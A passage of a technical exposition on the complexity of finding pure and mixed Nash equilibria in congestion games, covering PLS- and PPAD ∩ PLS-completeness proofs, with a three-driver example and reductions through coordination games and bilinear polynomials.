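A pure equilibrium is a local minimum of the potential Φ, where neighboring action profiles differ in one player's action, so finding one is a problem in PLS. *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) proved that this problem is PLS-complete in general but solvable in polynomial time for symmetric network games, where all players travel from the same start to the same destination and an edge's cost never falls as more players use it.

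Their algorithm for symmetric network games replaces each edge of the network with n parallel edges that carry one player each and cost c(1), c(2), …, c(n). A minimum-cost flow of n players through the new network uses the lower-cost copies of each edge first, so its cost is the lowest value of Φ. Standard algorithms find this flow in polynomial time. In the example, road A becomes three edges that cost 1, 2 and 3, and road B becomes three that cost 2, 4 and 6. The three lowest-cost edges have a total cost of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, which is the potential of the equilibrium.

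The hardness proof for general games starts from a weighted satisfiability problem. The idea is easiest to see in a special case of that problem, Local Max-Cut. Each vertex becomes a player who chooses a side of the cut. Each edge of weight w becomes two resources, one for each side, with delay 0 for one user and w for two. A player uses their side's resource for every edge at their vertex. The potential is then the total weight of the edges with both endpoints on the same side, and a pure equilibrium is a cut that cannot be improved by moving a single vertex.

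Finding a pure equilibrium is no easier when all players have the same actions, if those actions can be arbitrary sets of resources. Fabrikant and colleagues add a new resource for each player, a "badge", which causes no delay for one user and an extremely large delay for two. They attach player i's badge to each of player i's actions and let everyone choose from the combined list. At a pure equilibrium every badge has exactly one user, so each player takes the role of a different original player.

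Finding a pure Nash equilibrium is also PLS-complete in network games where players have different starts and destinations, though the proof is much longer. *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific Network Congestion Games* (Ackermann and Skopalik, 2008) showed that three players are enough for PLS-completeness if each may use only certain edges. The problem is easy when the number of resources is fixed.

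Each of the three PLS-complete kinds of game also has instances with a starting point from which selfish players need exponentially many improving moves to reach an equilibrium, whichever improving moves they make. This is true whether or not PLS contains hard problems.

### Mixed equilibria are KKT points

When players randomise, we can replace the potential by its expected value. In the example, let x, y and z be the probabilities with which the three drivers take road A. The expected potential is

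Φ(x, y, z) = 12 − 5(x + y + z) + 3(xy + yz + xz),

which agrees with the table when all three probabilities are 0 or 1. Its derivative with respect to x is 3(y + z) − 5. The first driver expects to pay 1 + y + z on road A and 6 − 2(y + z) on road B, and the difference between these costs is also 3(y + z) − 5. If it is negative, the driver should take A, which means raising x to 1. If it is positive, x should be 0, and only if it is zero can the driver randomise. These are exactly the conditions for a KKT point of Φ on the cube.

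The same argument works for any congestion game. If the other players' probabilities are fixed, the expected potential Φ is linear in player i's probabilities, and the coefficient of action a is the expected potential when i plays a. Averaging Rosenthal's argument over the other players' random choices shows that the difference between two of these coefficients equals the difference in player i's expected costs. At a KKT point, player i cannot lower Φ by moving probability from one action to another, so i uses only actions with the lowest expected cost. This holds for every player, so the point is an equilibrium. Conversely, at an equilibrium no player can lower Φ by changing their own probabilities, so every equilibrium is a KKT point. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou used this potential to place the search for approximate mixed equilibria in CLS. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network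 Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) gives a short proof that KKT points and equilibria are equivalent in games where pairs of players share payoffs.

If all three drivers use the same probability p, the derivative is zero when 6p = 5. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver therefore takes road A with probability 5/6 and has an expected cost of 8/3, which is worse than the cost of 2 that each has in the pure equilibrium. The symmetric equilibrium is a saddle point of Φ. Raising x by t and lowering y by t lowers the potential by 3t², so gradient descent moves away from this equilibrium after almost any disturbance.

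### Why mixed answers may make the task easier

Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, with all probabilities 0 or 1, so allowing mixed answers can only add solutions. The three-driver game has three pure equilibria, one for each choice of the driver who takes road B. Mixed strategies add four more: the symmetric one, and three in which one driver always takes A and the other two each take A with probability 2/3.

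Allowing mixed equilibria also gives a second proof that a solution exists, Nash's fixed-point argument, which puts the search for an approximate mixed equilibrium in PPAD. We can compute the expected cost of any action without an exponentially large table of costs for all combinations of actions. To do this, we add the players one at a time to find the probability distribution of the number of users of each resource. The problem is also in PLS, because we can look for a pure equilibrium and return it unchanged. It therefore lies in PPAD ∩ PLS and, like every problem there, is unlikely to be complete for either class.

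*Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) studies symmetric games, where all players have the same actions, and assumes that each resource's cost strictly increases with the number of users. It proves that the expected potential is strictly convex on the points where all players use the same probabilities for the resources, and that its minimum there is the only symmetric equilibrium. For the three drivers, this restricted potential is 12 − 15p + 9p², with its minimum at p = 5/6.

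If the input lists all the actions, cutting-plane methods can therefore approximate a mixed equilibrium of such a game to high precision in polynomial time. Finding a pure equilibrium remains PLS-complete. In the hard games with badges, some costs stay flat as users are added. If all costs are integers, we can add tiny amounts to make them strictly increasing without creating new pure equilibria.

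This shortcut doesn't extend to games where players have different actions. The badges turn such a game into a symmetric one, but in its symmetric equilibrium everyone randomises over all the roles. Two players may then end up with the same badge, so the result no longer describes an equilibrium of the original game. For general congestion games, Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS.

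### How precise the answer must be

Babichenko and Rubinstein study a problem whose input lists every player's actions, the costs of every resource, and a number ε > 0. The task is to find an ε-equilibrium, a choice of probabilities from which no player can deviate alone and lower their expected cost by more than ε.

The problem allows an error because mixed equilibria can be irrational. If the delay on road A is k² instead of k, the symmetric equilibrium satisfies 1 + 6p + 2p² = 6 − 4p, so p = (√35 − 5)/2, or about 0.458. A congestion game with finitely many players still always has a pure equilibrium, which is rational. With infinitely many drivers who each have a negligible effect, there may be no rational equilibrium. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) describes such a game with two roads, whose only equilibrium puts a share (√41 − 5)/2 of the traffic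 on one of them.

Requiring an exact equilibrium might take the problem out of PPAD ∩ PLS. It would still be in PLS, but Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, note that nobody has shown it to be in PPAD. Among fixed-point classes, the best known result is membership in FIXP, a class of problems about exact fixed points that appears to be much larger than PPAD. An ε-equilibrium can also be far from every exact one. For any n, Anagnostides and colleagues construct a game with 4n + 1 players that has an approximate equilibrium with an error proportional to 2^(−2ⁿ), yet this equilibrium differs from every exact one by 1/2 in some player's probability. For n = 10, the game has 41 players and the error is about 2⁻¹⁰²⁴.

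As with gradient descent, the problem is hard only if ε is exponentially small compared with the costs. If there are n players and m resources, and all costs lie between 0 and 1, the potential is at most nm. If players switch only when they save more than ε, each switch lowers the potential by more than ε, so they stop after fewer than nm/ε switches. For 100 players, 10 resources and ε = 0.01, this bound is 100,000. In the games built from Local Max-Cut, the weights can be exponentially large, and scaling them down to between 0 and 1 makes the differences between them exponentially small.

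A relative error bound is stricter, because a player with a low cost may then switch strategies for a tiny saving. Chien and Sinclair, in *Convergence to approximate Nash equilibria in congestion games*, proved that players in symmetric games still reach an approximate equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in n and 1/ε, provided that adding one user to a resource raises its cost by at most a bounded factor. These games include some where every path to an exact equilibrium is exponentially long. In general congestion games, however, finding even a relative approximation of a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete.

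### What players can reach quickly

Economists use equilibria to predict behaviour, but a prediction is suspect if no fast algorithm can compute it. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) quotes Kamal Jain's maxim: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market."

Correlated equilibria avoid this objection. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only their own action, and no player gains in expectation by disobeying. For example, the mediator could choose at random which of the three drivers takes road B. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to deviate before they hear their instructions, so the condition rules out fewer distributions.

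Players can approach a coarse correlated equilibrium without a mediator if they play repeatedly and learn from experience. A player's regret after T rounds is the total cost they incurred minus what the best single action would have cost them over the same rounds. Simple learning rules keep regret to the order of √T, whatever the others do. If everyone uses such a rule, the combinations of actions they play, weighted by how often each occurs, form a coarse correlated equilibrium with an error of order 1/√T.

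This matters for the price of anarchy, the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the three-driver game it is 1 for pure equilibria and 8/6 for mixed ones. Let C(s) be the total cost of a choice of actions s, and let s* be the choice with the lowest total. If every cost has the form ak + b with a, b ≥ 0, and each player in turn considers switching alone from s to their action in s*, the costs they would pay add up to at most

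(5/3)·C(s*) + (1/3)·C(s).

No player gains from such a switch at an equilibrium, so C(s) is at most this sum, which gives C(s) ≤ (5/2)·C(s*). The argument compares each player's cost only with that of one fixed action, so the bound also holds on average for mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 5/2 even if the players never find a Nash equilibrium. Babichenko and Rubinstein see the hardness of mixed equilibria as a further reason to prove such bounds for solutions that players can actually reach.

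Piliouras and colleagues accept the bound but doubt that it describes what learning players do. They construct low-regret learning rules that settle on actions that are worse than another available action, whatever the other players choose. They also prove that the pure equilibria that make the 5/2 bound tight are saddle points of the potential, which natural learning rules almost never reach. The equilibrium with the highest total cost in the three-driver game is also a saddle point.

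## How were mixed equilibria of congestion games proved complete?

A mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is a KKT point of the expected potential, so finding one is no harder than finding where gradient descent stops. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that it is no easier either. They turn any smooth function on the unit square into a congestion game in which every equilibrium reveals a point where gradient descent on the function stops. The reduction has two stages:

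gradient descent on the square → games with shared five-player payoffs → congestion games.

Since the problem on the square is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, the other two are as well. Players in these games maximise payoffs, so they try to increase the function φ on the square. Replacing φ with −φ turns this ascent into descent.

### From shared payoffs to resources

The games in the middle of the chain are polytensor identical-interest games. In a c-polytensor game, a player's payoff is a sum of terms, each of which depends on the actions of only c players. The game has identical interests if all members of each group S of c players receive the same amount u_S(a_S), where a_S lists their actions. Giving every player the sum U of all terms would not change anyone's incentives, because the terms added to a player's payoff do not depend on that player's action. We can therefore treat all players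 as maximising U. For c = 2, these are the network coordination games from the list of seven candidates.

To obtain a congestion game, create one resource for every group S and every combination a_S of actions that its members could play. A player who chooses an action uses all the resources whose combination contains that action for that player. The resource for a_S then has c users exactly when every member of S plays their part of a_S. If M_S is the highest payoff the group can get, let the resource cost each user

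M_S − u_S(a_S) if it has c users, and 0 if it has fewer.

Of all the resources that belong to S, only the one for the combination actually played has c users. Each member of S therefore pays M_S − u_S(a_S) on account of this group. Over all groups, a player's cost is a constant minus their payoff in the original game, so the two games have the same equilibria, pure and mixed. (Babichenko and Rubinstein simply let the resource pay u_S(a_S). The constant M_S keeps costs from being negative or falling as users join.)

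For example, let two players each choose A or B, with a shared payoff of 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. The congestion game has four resources:

| Resource | Player 1 uses it when playing | Player 2 uses it when playing | Cost for two users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | 0 |
| AB | A | B | 3 |
| BA | B | A | 3 |
| BB | B | B | 2 |

If both play B, player 1 uses BA and BB, and player 2 uses AB and BB. Only BB has two users, so each player's cost is 2, which is 3 minus their payoff of 1. A player who switched to A would have a cost of 3.

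With n players and m actions each, the construction needs at most n^c · m^c resources, which is polynomial for fixed c. A payoff that depended on all n players would need mⁿ resources. The rest of the proof must therefore express a search for a stopping point of φ using terms that each involve at most five players.

### Imitation

Suppose two players choose the coordinates x₁ and x₂ of a point in the square, and both receive φ(x). At a pure equilibrium neither can gain from a small change, so x is a stopping point. But a mixed equilibrium may not correspond to any stopping point. Let player 1 choose 0.2 or 0.8, which are both best replies, with probability 1/2 each, and let player 2 choose 0.5. If φ rises with x₂ at (0.2, 0.5) and falls equally fast at (0.8, 0.5), player 2 expects no gain from a small move. Yet neither point is a stopping point, and their average, (0.5, 0.5), need not be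 one either.

To force the players' choices together, Babichenko and Rubinstein add two players who choose a second point y, and give all four the payoff

U = −‖x − y‖² + εφ(x)

for a small ε > 0. The players randomise independently, so in each coordinate the expected penalty is

E[(x − y)²] = (E[x] − E[y])² + Var[x] + Var[y].

The y-players therefore do best by choosing the average of x. The x-players do best near the average of y, because φ has too little weight to make moving far from it worthwhile. If the slope of φ is at most 1, they stay within ε/2 of that average. The gradient of a smooth function is nearly constant over such a small region.

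The players still climb φ. Suppose x and y coincide, ε = 0.01, and φ has slope 1 in the first coordinate. Increasing x₁ by t adds 0.01t to the payoff through φ and subtracts t² for worse imitation. A step of 0.005 therefore adds 0.00005 and subtracts 0.000025, a net gain of 0.000025, while a step of 0.02 would lose 0.0002. Once x has moved, the y-players gain by catching up, and x can move again. At an equilibrium with slope 1, the x-player would have to be 0.005 ahead of the average of y while y equals the average of x, which is impossible. So at an equilibrium, either the slope is close to zero or the edge of the square prevents further movement.

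### Bits and vetoes

This game has infinitely many actions, and rounding them still leaves too many, because the problem is hard only at exponentially high precision. The reduction divides each side of the square into (6L/ε)³ cells, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient and ε the precision of the original problem. For the landscape that encodes the two eight-node examples, with L = 2³⁸ and ε = 0.01, this is about 2¹⁴² cells, too many for a single player to have an action for each.

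Babichenko and Rubinstein therefore replace each player with a team of bit-players, who each choose one binary digit of the coordinate. The squared distance between two binary numbers expands into products of pairs of digits, so each term involves few players. But a team can get stuck. With three digits, suppose the x-team is at 011, which is 3/8, and wants to reach 100, which is 4/8. A single bit-player can change 011 only to 111, 001 or 010, all of which are further from 4/8. All three players would have to switch at once, so 011 is an equilibrium unrelated to φ.

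A Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ in only one digit, does not solve this. Whether flipping the last digit raises or lowers the number depends on the parity of all the other digits, so the last bit-player's payoff would have to depend on all the other bit-players.

Instead, each team gets a veto player, who may override all digits from some position onwards with a fixed pattern, such as 011…1 or 100…0. In the example, the veto player overrides all three digits with 100, so the team's number becomes 4/8 when just one player changes strategy. A tiny extra payoff rewards each overridden bit-player for choosing the digit that would be best if the override were lifted for that player alone, which leads them to 1, 0 and 0. Another tiny payoff rewards the veto player for overriding fewer digits, so the veto player withdraws once the bit-players have adjusted. The team is then at 100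 without a veto and ready for its next move.

The veto player also discourages bit-players from randomising. Suppose the team's target is 2/8, the last two digits are 0, and the first bit-player plays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The number averages 2/8, but it is always either 0 or 4/8, so it always misses the target by 2/8. Overriding the digits with 001 or 011 misses by only 1/8, so the veto player does that. The veto player can also use 00…0, 11…1, 0011…1 and 1100…0, so that it has a suitable pattern for every such case.

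### A circuit made of players

The payoff still contains φ(x), which depends on all the digits of x through a circuit. Babichenko and Rubinstein also replace the circuit with players. Each wire gets a player who chooses 0 or 1, and every player receives a penalty if that choice differs from the gate's output on the choices of the players who feed it.

In the PPAD-completeness proof for general games, a gadget player can have a payoff that doesn't depend on what happens later in the circuit. Here the payoffs are shared, so a player might choose a wrong value to avoid a penalty at a later gate. To prevent this, the penalties shrink with depth, with a penalty of 4⁻ᵈ for an error at depth d. Each wire feeds at most two later gates, so a wrong value could avoid at most 2 · 4⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ in later penalties, which is half the penalty for the error itself. Every circuit player therefore computes the correct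 value if the inputs to the circuit are not random. Fearnley and colleagues, who also use shrinking weights in their quadratic polynomials, trace the idea to a 1990 proof of PLS-completeness by Mark Krentel.

The new players introduce a delay. When x moves to a higher point, the output of the circuit stays the same until the circuit players adjust, so the x-players gain nothing from their move. The circuit therefore also computes

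Δⱼ = φ(next grid point in direction j) − φ(current grid point),

and the payoff includes yⱼΔⱼ with a small weight. If φ rises in direction j, the y-team gains as soon as it increases yⱼ. The y-team now leads the climb, and the x-team follows by imitation.

### Crossing from one cell to the next

Eventually x must enter a new cell of the grid, which changes the circuit's input. The players who read the input then have the wrong values, and the penalty is far larger than the benefit of following y a little further, so the x-team would stop at the first cell boundary it meets, whatever the slope there.

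The teams choose numbers with many more digits than the circuit reads, so the difficulty arises only at the boundaries, where the digits it reads change. If the circuit reads the first three of six digits, x can move from 011000 to 011111 without changing the input, and only the step to 100000 causes trouble.

Next, the reduction replaces the single point x with several samples. Three x-teams per coordinate try to match yⱼ − s, yⱼ and yⱼ + s, where the shift s is much smaller than a cell but much larger than the teams' usual errors. At most one of the three can then be stuck at a boundary. Combining the teams for the two coordinates gives nine points, each with its own circuit. PPAD-completeness proofs average over similar samples, but averaging does not help here because the penalty at one stuck sample is exponentially larger than the pull of the slope at all the others.

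So a guide player chooses one of the nine points, and the circuits of the other eight count for almost nothing. For one coordinate in which φ rises, the climb then works as follows:

1. The y-team moves up by the smallest possible amount, and the x-teams follow, until the team that aims at y + s reaches a boundary and stops.
2. The other two teams keep following y. The stopped team now misses its target, so the guide player avoids it.
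3. With its circuits almost weightless, the stopped team crosses the boundary, and its circuit players adjust to the new input.
4. Its circuit now computes a higher value of φ, so the guide player prefers it, and the other two teams are free to cross when they reach the boundary.

All teams are then in the next cell, and the climb continues until φ is nearly the same at neighbouring grid points or the teams reach the edge of the square.

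This only works if the parts of the common payoff have very different weights. From largest to smallest, they are:

| Part of the payoff | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Teams match their targets |
| Circuit | The chosen point's circuit players compute correctly |
| Potential | The guide player chooses a point with high φ |
| Slope | The y-teams move uphill |
| Tidying up | Overridden bit-players correct their digits, and vetoes become shorter |

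The term that involves the most players comes from imitation at the chosen point. It multiplies a digit of x by a digit of y. Each digit depends on a bit-player and a veto player, and the guide player determines the weight, so the term involves five players.

### Why every equilibrium gives a solution

The climb shows that one sequence of improving moves ends in the right place, but the reduction has to work for every equilibrium, including those where many players randomise. Most of the proof is devoted to showing this. It takes the groups of players one at a time, starting from the most significant digit, and shows that each group hardly randomises, so that each team ends up with a well-defined location.

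In the last step, subtracting each x-team's shift from its location gives an estimate of yⱼ. The y-team does best at a weighted average of the three estimates plus an uphill push proportional to Δⱼ. If all three x-teams match their targets, every estimate equals yⱼ, and so does the average. The push must then be zero, up to a rounding error, so φ has almost no slope.

Now suppose the slope is not negligible. Some team must miss its target, and the same calculation shows that it lags behind, on the downhill side. There are two cases:

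- If the team is still below a cell boundary that its target has passed, the guide player can choose another team that matches its target, has a correct circuit and computes a value of φ at least as high. The guide player therefore avoids the lagging team, which is then free to cross and match its target.
- If the team has already crossed the boundary, its target lies further uphill in the same cell. It can move there without changing the circuit's input.

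Either way, the team would not miss its target at equilibrium, a contradiction. A separate argument covers targets that the shift s places outside the square. The proof also works for approximate equilibria if the error is much smaller than the smallest weight squared, and hence exponentially small.

The exponentially small weights are unavoidable unless the whole class is easy, because players quickly reach a pure equilibrium when all costs are integers of polynomial size. The quadratic polynomials of Deligkas and colleagues remain hard even with small integer coefficients because they may contain squares, which allow all KKT points to lie away from the corners of the box.

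### Polynomials of degree five and CCLS

The expected payoff in the constructed game is a polynomial in the players' probabilities, with degree at most 5 because no term involves more than five players. Its KKT points over all mixed strategies are the equilibria. To turn this into a problem on a cube, Babichenko and Rubinstein have to drop the condition that each player's probabilities add up to 1. They let every probability range from 0 to 2 and maximise

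U − C · Σᵢ (sᵢ − 1)²,

where sᵢ is the sum of player i's "probabilities" and C is a very large number. At a KKT point, every sᵢ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Dividing player i's numbers by sᵢ gives genuine probabilities, and these form an equilibrium. If player i could gain by shifting probability to another action, the same shift with sᵢ held fixed would raise U without changing the penalty. The penalty has degree 2, so the polynomial still has degree 5.

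This proves completeness for four versions of the gradient descent problem on a cube with any number of dimensions. In minimisation terms, the function can be:

- any smooth function computed by an arithmetic circuit
- such a function that is also convex in each variable separately
- a polynomial written out as a sum of terms
- a polynomial of degree at most 5 in which each term is convex in each variable separately.

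Convexity in each variable separately is much weaker than ordinary convexity. The function xy is linear, and therefore convex, in x and in y, but it has a saddle point at the origin. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had defined a subclass of PPAD ∩ PLS for such functions, called CCLS ("convex CLS"). Its defining problem asks for a point where no small move in a single component lowers the function by more than a given amount. They placed all four types of game from their list of seven problems in CCLS. For congestion games, this is possible because the expected potential is linear in each player's own probabilities. Since CCLS contains a complete problem for the larger class,

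CCLS = PPAD ∩ PLS.

Convexity in each variable separately thus makes the problem no easier in the worst case.

### What the proof relied on and left open

Finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game was the first problem without a circuit in its input to be proved complete for PPAD ∩ PLS or any of its known subclasses. The reduction translates the circuit for φ into the game's costs.

Babichenko and Rubinstein began this work independently of the theorem about the unit square. Their argument shows that the congestion and gradient descent problems are equally hard, but they needed the theorem to show how hard. The theorem also simplified the proof, because with three shifts per coordinate, two dimensions require only nine samples, while n dimensions would require 3ⁿ, too many for the guide player to choose from. The reduction also needs φ to satisfy the smoothness bound given in the input,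 and the hard instances on the square always do. They presented the result at STOC 2021.

The theorem is about worst-case games. For games with pairwise shared payoffs, researchers have studied how quickly local search finds a pure equilibrium after small random changes to the payoffs. Babichenko and Rubinstein left open whether mixed equilibria would allow better results of this kind, and whether the approach extends to general congestion games.

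They also left open the case of network congestion games, where every action is a path between two points. In the constructed games, each action is a set of resources that match it in a list of combinations, and these sets need not be paths in a common network. Fearnley and colleagues named this case and polynomials of degree below 5 as targets for further work.

The method did not work for network coordination games, where all interactions are between two players, but for a different reason. The guide player has to switch interactions between other players on and off, so even an interaction between two players becomes a term with three. The later proof for quadratic polynomials uses no guide player, but it did not settle these games either. As Anagnostides and colleagues point out, it relies on squares of variables, which cannot occur in the potential of a network coordination game because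 that potential is linear in each player's own probabilities.

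## Does the hardness survive in road networks and pairwise games?

Both kinds of game that Babichenko and Rubinstein left open turned out to be equally hard. In September 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan proved that three problems are complete for PPAD ∩ PLS:

- finding a mixed equilibrium of a network congestion game, even if the travel time on each edge is proportional to the number of players who use it
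- finding a mixed equilibrium of a network coordination game, even if every player has only two actions
- finding a KKT point on [0,1]ⁿ of a bilinear polynomial, which is a quadratic polynomial without squares, such as xy − x.

The question about network congestion games had been open since at least 2006, and the question about coordination games had been open since 2011, when Daskalakis and Papadimitriou included them in their list of seven candidates. The five-player construction settled neither question, because its actions need not be paths and its interactions are not all pairwise. The proof for Quadratic-KKT left the question about bilinear polynomials open because it needs squared terms.

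### Pairwise games as polynomials

Coordination games with two actions and bilinear polynomials are two forms of the same problem. If zᵢ is the probability that player i chooses action 1, the expected potential is a bilinear polynomial, and its KKT points are the equilibria. Conversely, suppose we want to minimise

Σᵢ βᵢzᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ.

We create a player for each variable and give players i and j a payoff of −wᵢⱼ each on their shared edge if both choose 1, and 0 otherwise. For the linear terms, we add one extra player, whose choice has no effect, with an edge to each player i that has payoff −βᵢ if i chooses 1. Player i then gains from choosing 1 exactly when raising zᵢ lowers the polynomial. We can shift and rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 without changing anyone's incentives.

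For example, the polynomial xy − (x + y)/2 becomes a game where each of two players earns 1/2 for choosing 1, but each loses 1 if both do. In equilibrium, either exactly one of them chooses 1 or each chooses 1 with probability 1/2. The KKT points are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2).

### Why the equilibria can be exact

Babichenko and Rubinstein had to allow an error ε because mixed equilibria can be irrational. In pairwise games, a player's expected payoff from an action is linear in the other players' probabilities, so there is always a rational solution of polynomial length, as with Quadratic-KKT.

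Fearnley and colleagues prove that, for any quadratic polynomial, a sufficiently accurate approximate solution is enough to find an exact one. Given an ε-KKT point, they keep the variables that are exactly 0 or 1 fixed and choose the others to minimise the largest violation of the KKT conditions. This is a linear program, so its optimal value is a fraction with polynomially many bits. We can therefore compute in advance an ε so small that the optimal value is either 0 or greater than ε, whichever variables are fixed. The given point violates the conditions by at most ε, so the optimal value must be 0, and the program returns an exact KKT point. The argument fails for polynomials of degree 3 because their derivatives are not linear.

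Congestion games with linear travel times also have exact rational equilibria. A large network may contain exponentially many paths, but a player's choice affects the expected travel times only through the probability of using each edge. In a network with m edges, a player can produce any such probabilities by randomising over at most m + 1 paths, so the answer can list those paths.

### Two copies of every variable

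The proof reduces Quadratic-KKT to the bilinear problem. An obvious way to remove squares from a quadratic polynomial p is to give every variable z two copies, x and y, and replace z² by xy. Let p(z) = z²/2 − z/2, whose only KKT point on the interval from 0 to 1 is 1/2. Doubling p and splitting the variable gives

P(x, y) = xy − (x + y)/2,

which equals 2p(z) when x = y = z. This is the polynomial from the two-player example. At the KKT point (1/2, 1/2) the copies agree on the right answer, but at (0, 1) and (1, 0) they disagree.

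Averaging the two copies does not work in general, though it does here, where the average of 0 and 1 is 1/2. For example, the only KKT point of z²/2 − z/4 is 1/4, but its two-copy version has KKT points at (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose coordinates average to 1/2. We also cannot add the penalty (x − y)², because it contains squares.

No other bilinear penalty can make the copies agree on a KKT point of p every time. A bilinear polynomial is linear in each variable separately, so from a point where its value is lowest, we can move the variables one at a time to 0 or 1 without raising it. The resulting point is still a minimum, and hence a KKT point. Since z²/2 − z/2 has no KKT point at 0 or 1, a reduction needs another way to read a solution from the KKT points of the new polynomial where every variable is 0 or 1.

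Finding these Boolean points must also be hard, or the bilinear problem would be easy. A Boolean point is a KKT point exactly when flipping any one variable between 0 and 1 does not lower the polynomial. As in congestion games, local search finds such a point quickly if all coefficients are integers of polynomial size. Deligkas and colleagues point out that the reduction therefore cannot avoid exponentially large coefficients. Finding KKT points of quadratic polynomials remains hard if either squared terms or large coefficients are excluded, but not if both are.

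### A local search over bits

Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan make the Boolean points useful by restating the search for a KKT point of p as a local search over bits. They divide each side of the cube [0,1]ᵐ into steps of length δ = 1/(2ᵏ − 1), so that k bits describe each coordinate of a grid point. A move changes one coordinate by one step. Write

p(z) = ½zᵀQz + cᵀz,

scaled so that no diagonal entry of Q exceeds 1 in absolute value. Let Fᵢ be the derivative of p with respect to zᵢ. If a step up in coordinate i does not lower p, then

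0 ≤ δFᵢ + (δ²/2)Qᵢᵢ,

so Fᵢ is at least −δ/2. Similarly, Fᵢ is at most δ/2 if a step down does not lower p. Every local minimum on the grid is therefore a δ/2-KKT point, and if δ is small enough, the linear program turns it into an exact one. For p(z) = z²/2 − z/2 and k = 2, the grid points are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The local minima are 1/3 and 2/3, and the linear program moves either of them to 1/2.

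This is a PLS problem, so it reduces to Local Max-Cut. Represent a cut by bits b₁, …, bₙ that give the side of each vertex, and let h be minus its weight:

h(b) = −Σ w_qr(b_q + b_r − 2b_q·b_r), summed over the edges between vertices q and r.

This polynomial is bilinear with integer coefficients, and each of its local minima over bits reveals a KKT point of p.

Using h alone is not enough, because its KKT points may have fractional values. If every b_q is 1/2, all the derivatives of h are zero whatever the weights. In the corresponding game, every player tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium, and it contains no information about the graph. The reduction therefore combines h, which handles the Boolean KKT points, with the two-copy polynomial, which handles the others.

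### Two ways of decoding

For each bit of h, the reduction creates a block with two copies x and y of all m variables of p, and two control variables, s and s′. Let s̄ be the average of the controls, and let D be the sum of the differences xᵢ − yᵢ. The value that the block passes to h is

u = s̄ − τD,

where τ > 0 is so small that u stays close to s̄. The complete polynomial is

Φ = h(u₁, …, uₙ) + Σ ( (τ²/4)·P̂(x, y) + (τ/4)·s̄D − ss′/8 ),

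where the sum runs over the blocks. P̂ is the two-copy version of p minus all products (xᵢ − yᵢ)(xⱼ − yⱼ) with i < j. No term contains a square, because h only multiplies values from different blocks.

The coefficients are chosen so that a single number R determines how h affects both the controls and the copies. For the block of bit q, R is the derivative of h with respect to u_q, minus u_q/4. The derivatives of Φ are then

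∂Φ/∂s = R/2 + (s − s′)/16,
∂Φ/∂s′ = R/2 − (s − s′)/16,
∂Φ/∂xᵢ = (τ²/4)(Fᵢ + (1 − Qᵢᵢ/2)(xᵢ − yᵢ)) − τR,
∂Φ/∂yᵢ = (τ²/4)(Fᵢ − (1 − Qᵢᵢ/2)(xᵢ − yᵢ)) + τR,

with Fᵢ taken at the average of the two copies.

At a KKT point, the two controls of a block are always equal. If s were larger than s′, then s would be above 0 and s′ below 1, so the KKT conditions would require ∂Φ/∂s ≤ 0 and ∂Φ/∂s′ ≥ 0. This is impossible because ∂Φ/∂s exceeds ∂Φ/∂s′ by (s − s′)/8. The same argument rules out s < s′. The next step depends on whether any control is fractional.

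If a block's control is fractional, meaning that s = s′ lies strictly between 0 and 1, both control derivatives must be zero. Then R = 0, and the term that could make the copies differ vanishes. If xᵢ were larger than yᵢ, its derivative would also be larger, because 1 − Qᵢᵢ/2 is at least 1/2, and this leads to the same contradiction as for the controls. The copies therefore agree, and both derivatives equal (τ²/4)Fᵢ. The KKT conditions for Φ then become those for p, so the copies' common value in any one such block solves the original problem.

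Suppose all the controls are Boolean, so that they form a string of bits b. The values passed to h differ so little from b that R is within 9/16 of the derivative of h at b. That derivative is an integer, so if it is not zero, R has the same sign. If b_q = 0, the KKT condition requires R ≥ 0, so the derivative cannot be negative, and changing b_q to 1 does not lower h. If b_q = 1, the signs are reversed, and changing b_q to 0 does not lower h either. So b is a local minimum of h, which gives a KKT point of p through the grid.

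A small example shows both cases. Let p(z) = z²/2 − z/2, and replace the real h, which would be huge, with the one for a graph with a single edge of weight 1. There are two blocks, and τ is 1/12. Φ has exactly three KKT points:

| Controls in blocks 1 and 2 | Copies (x, y) in block 1 | Copies (x, y) in block 2 | What the decoder uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/7 and 4/7 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | the copies, which give z = 1/2 |
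| 0 and 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | the controls, which cut the edge |
| 1 and 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | the controls, which cut the edge |

At the Boolean points the copies disagree as much as they did in the naive construction, but the decoder ignores them.

As in the hardness proof for Either-Solution, the solver may answer either of two encodings of the same instance. Here one polynomial contains both encodings, and the controls indicate which one the solver answered.

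### From pairs to roads

The extension to network congestion games adapts a proof by Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006) that finding a pure equilibrium of such a game is PLS-complete. Their proof, in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, simplified an earlier one by using a grid where the routes of any two players cross exactly once, so the cost at the crossing can represent their interaction.

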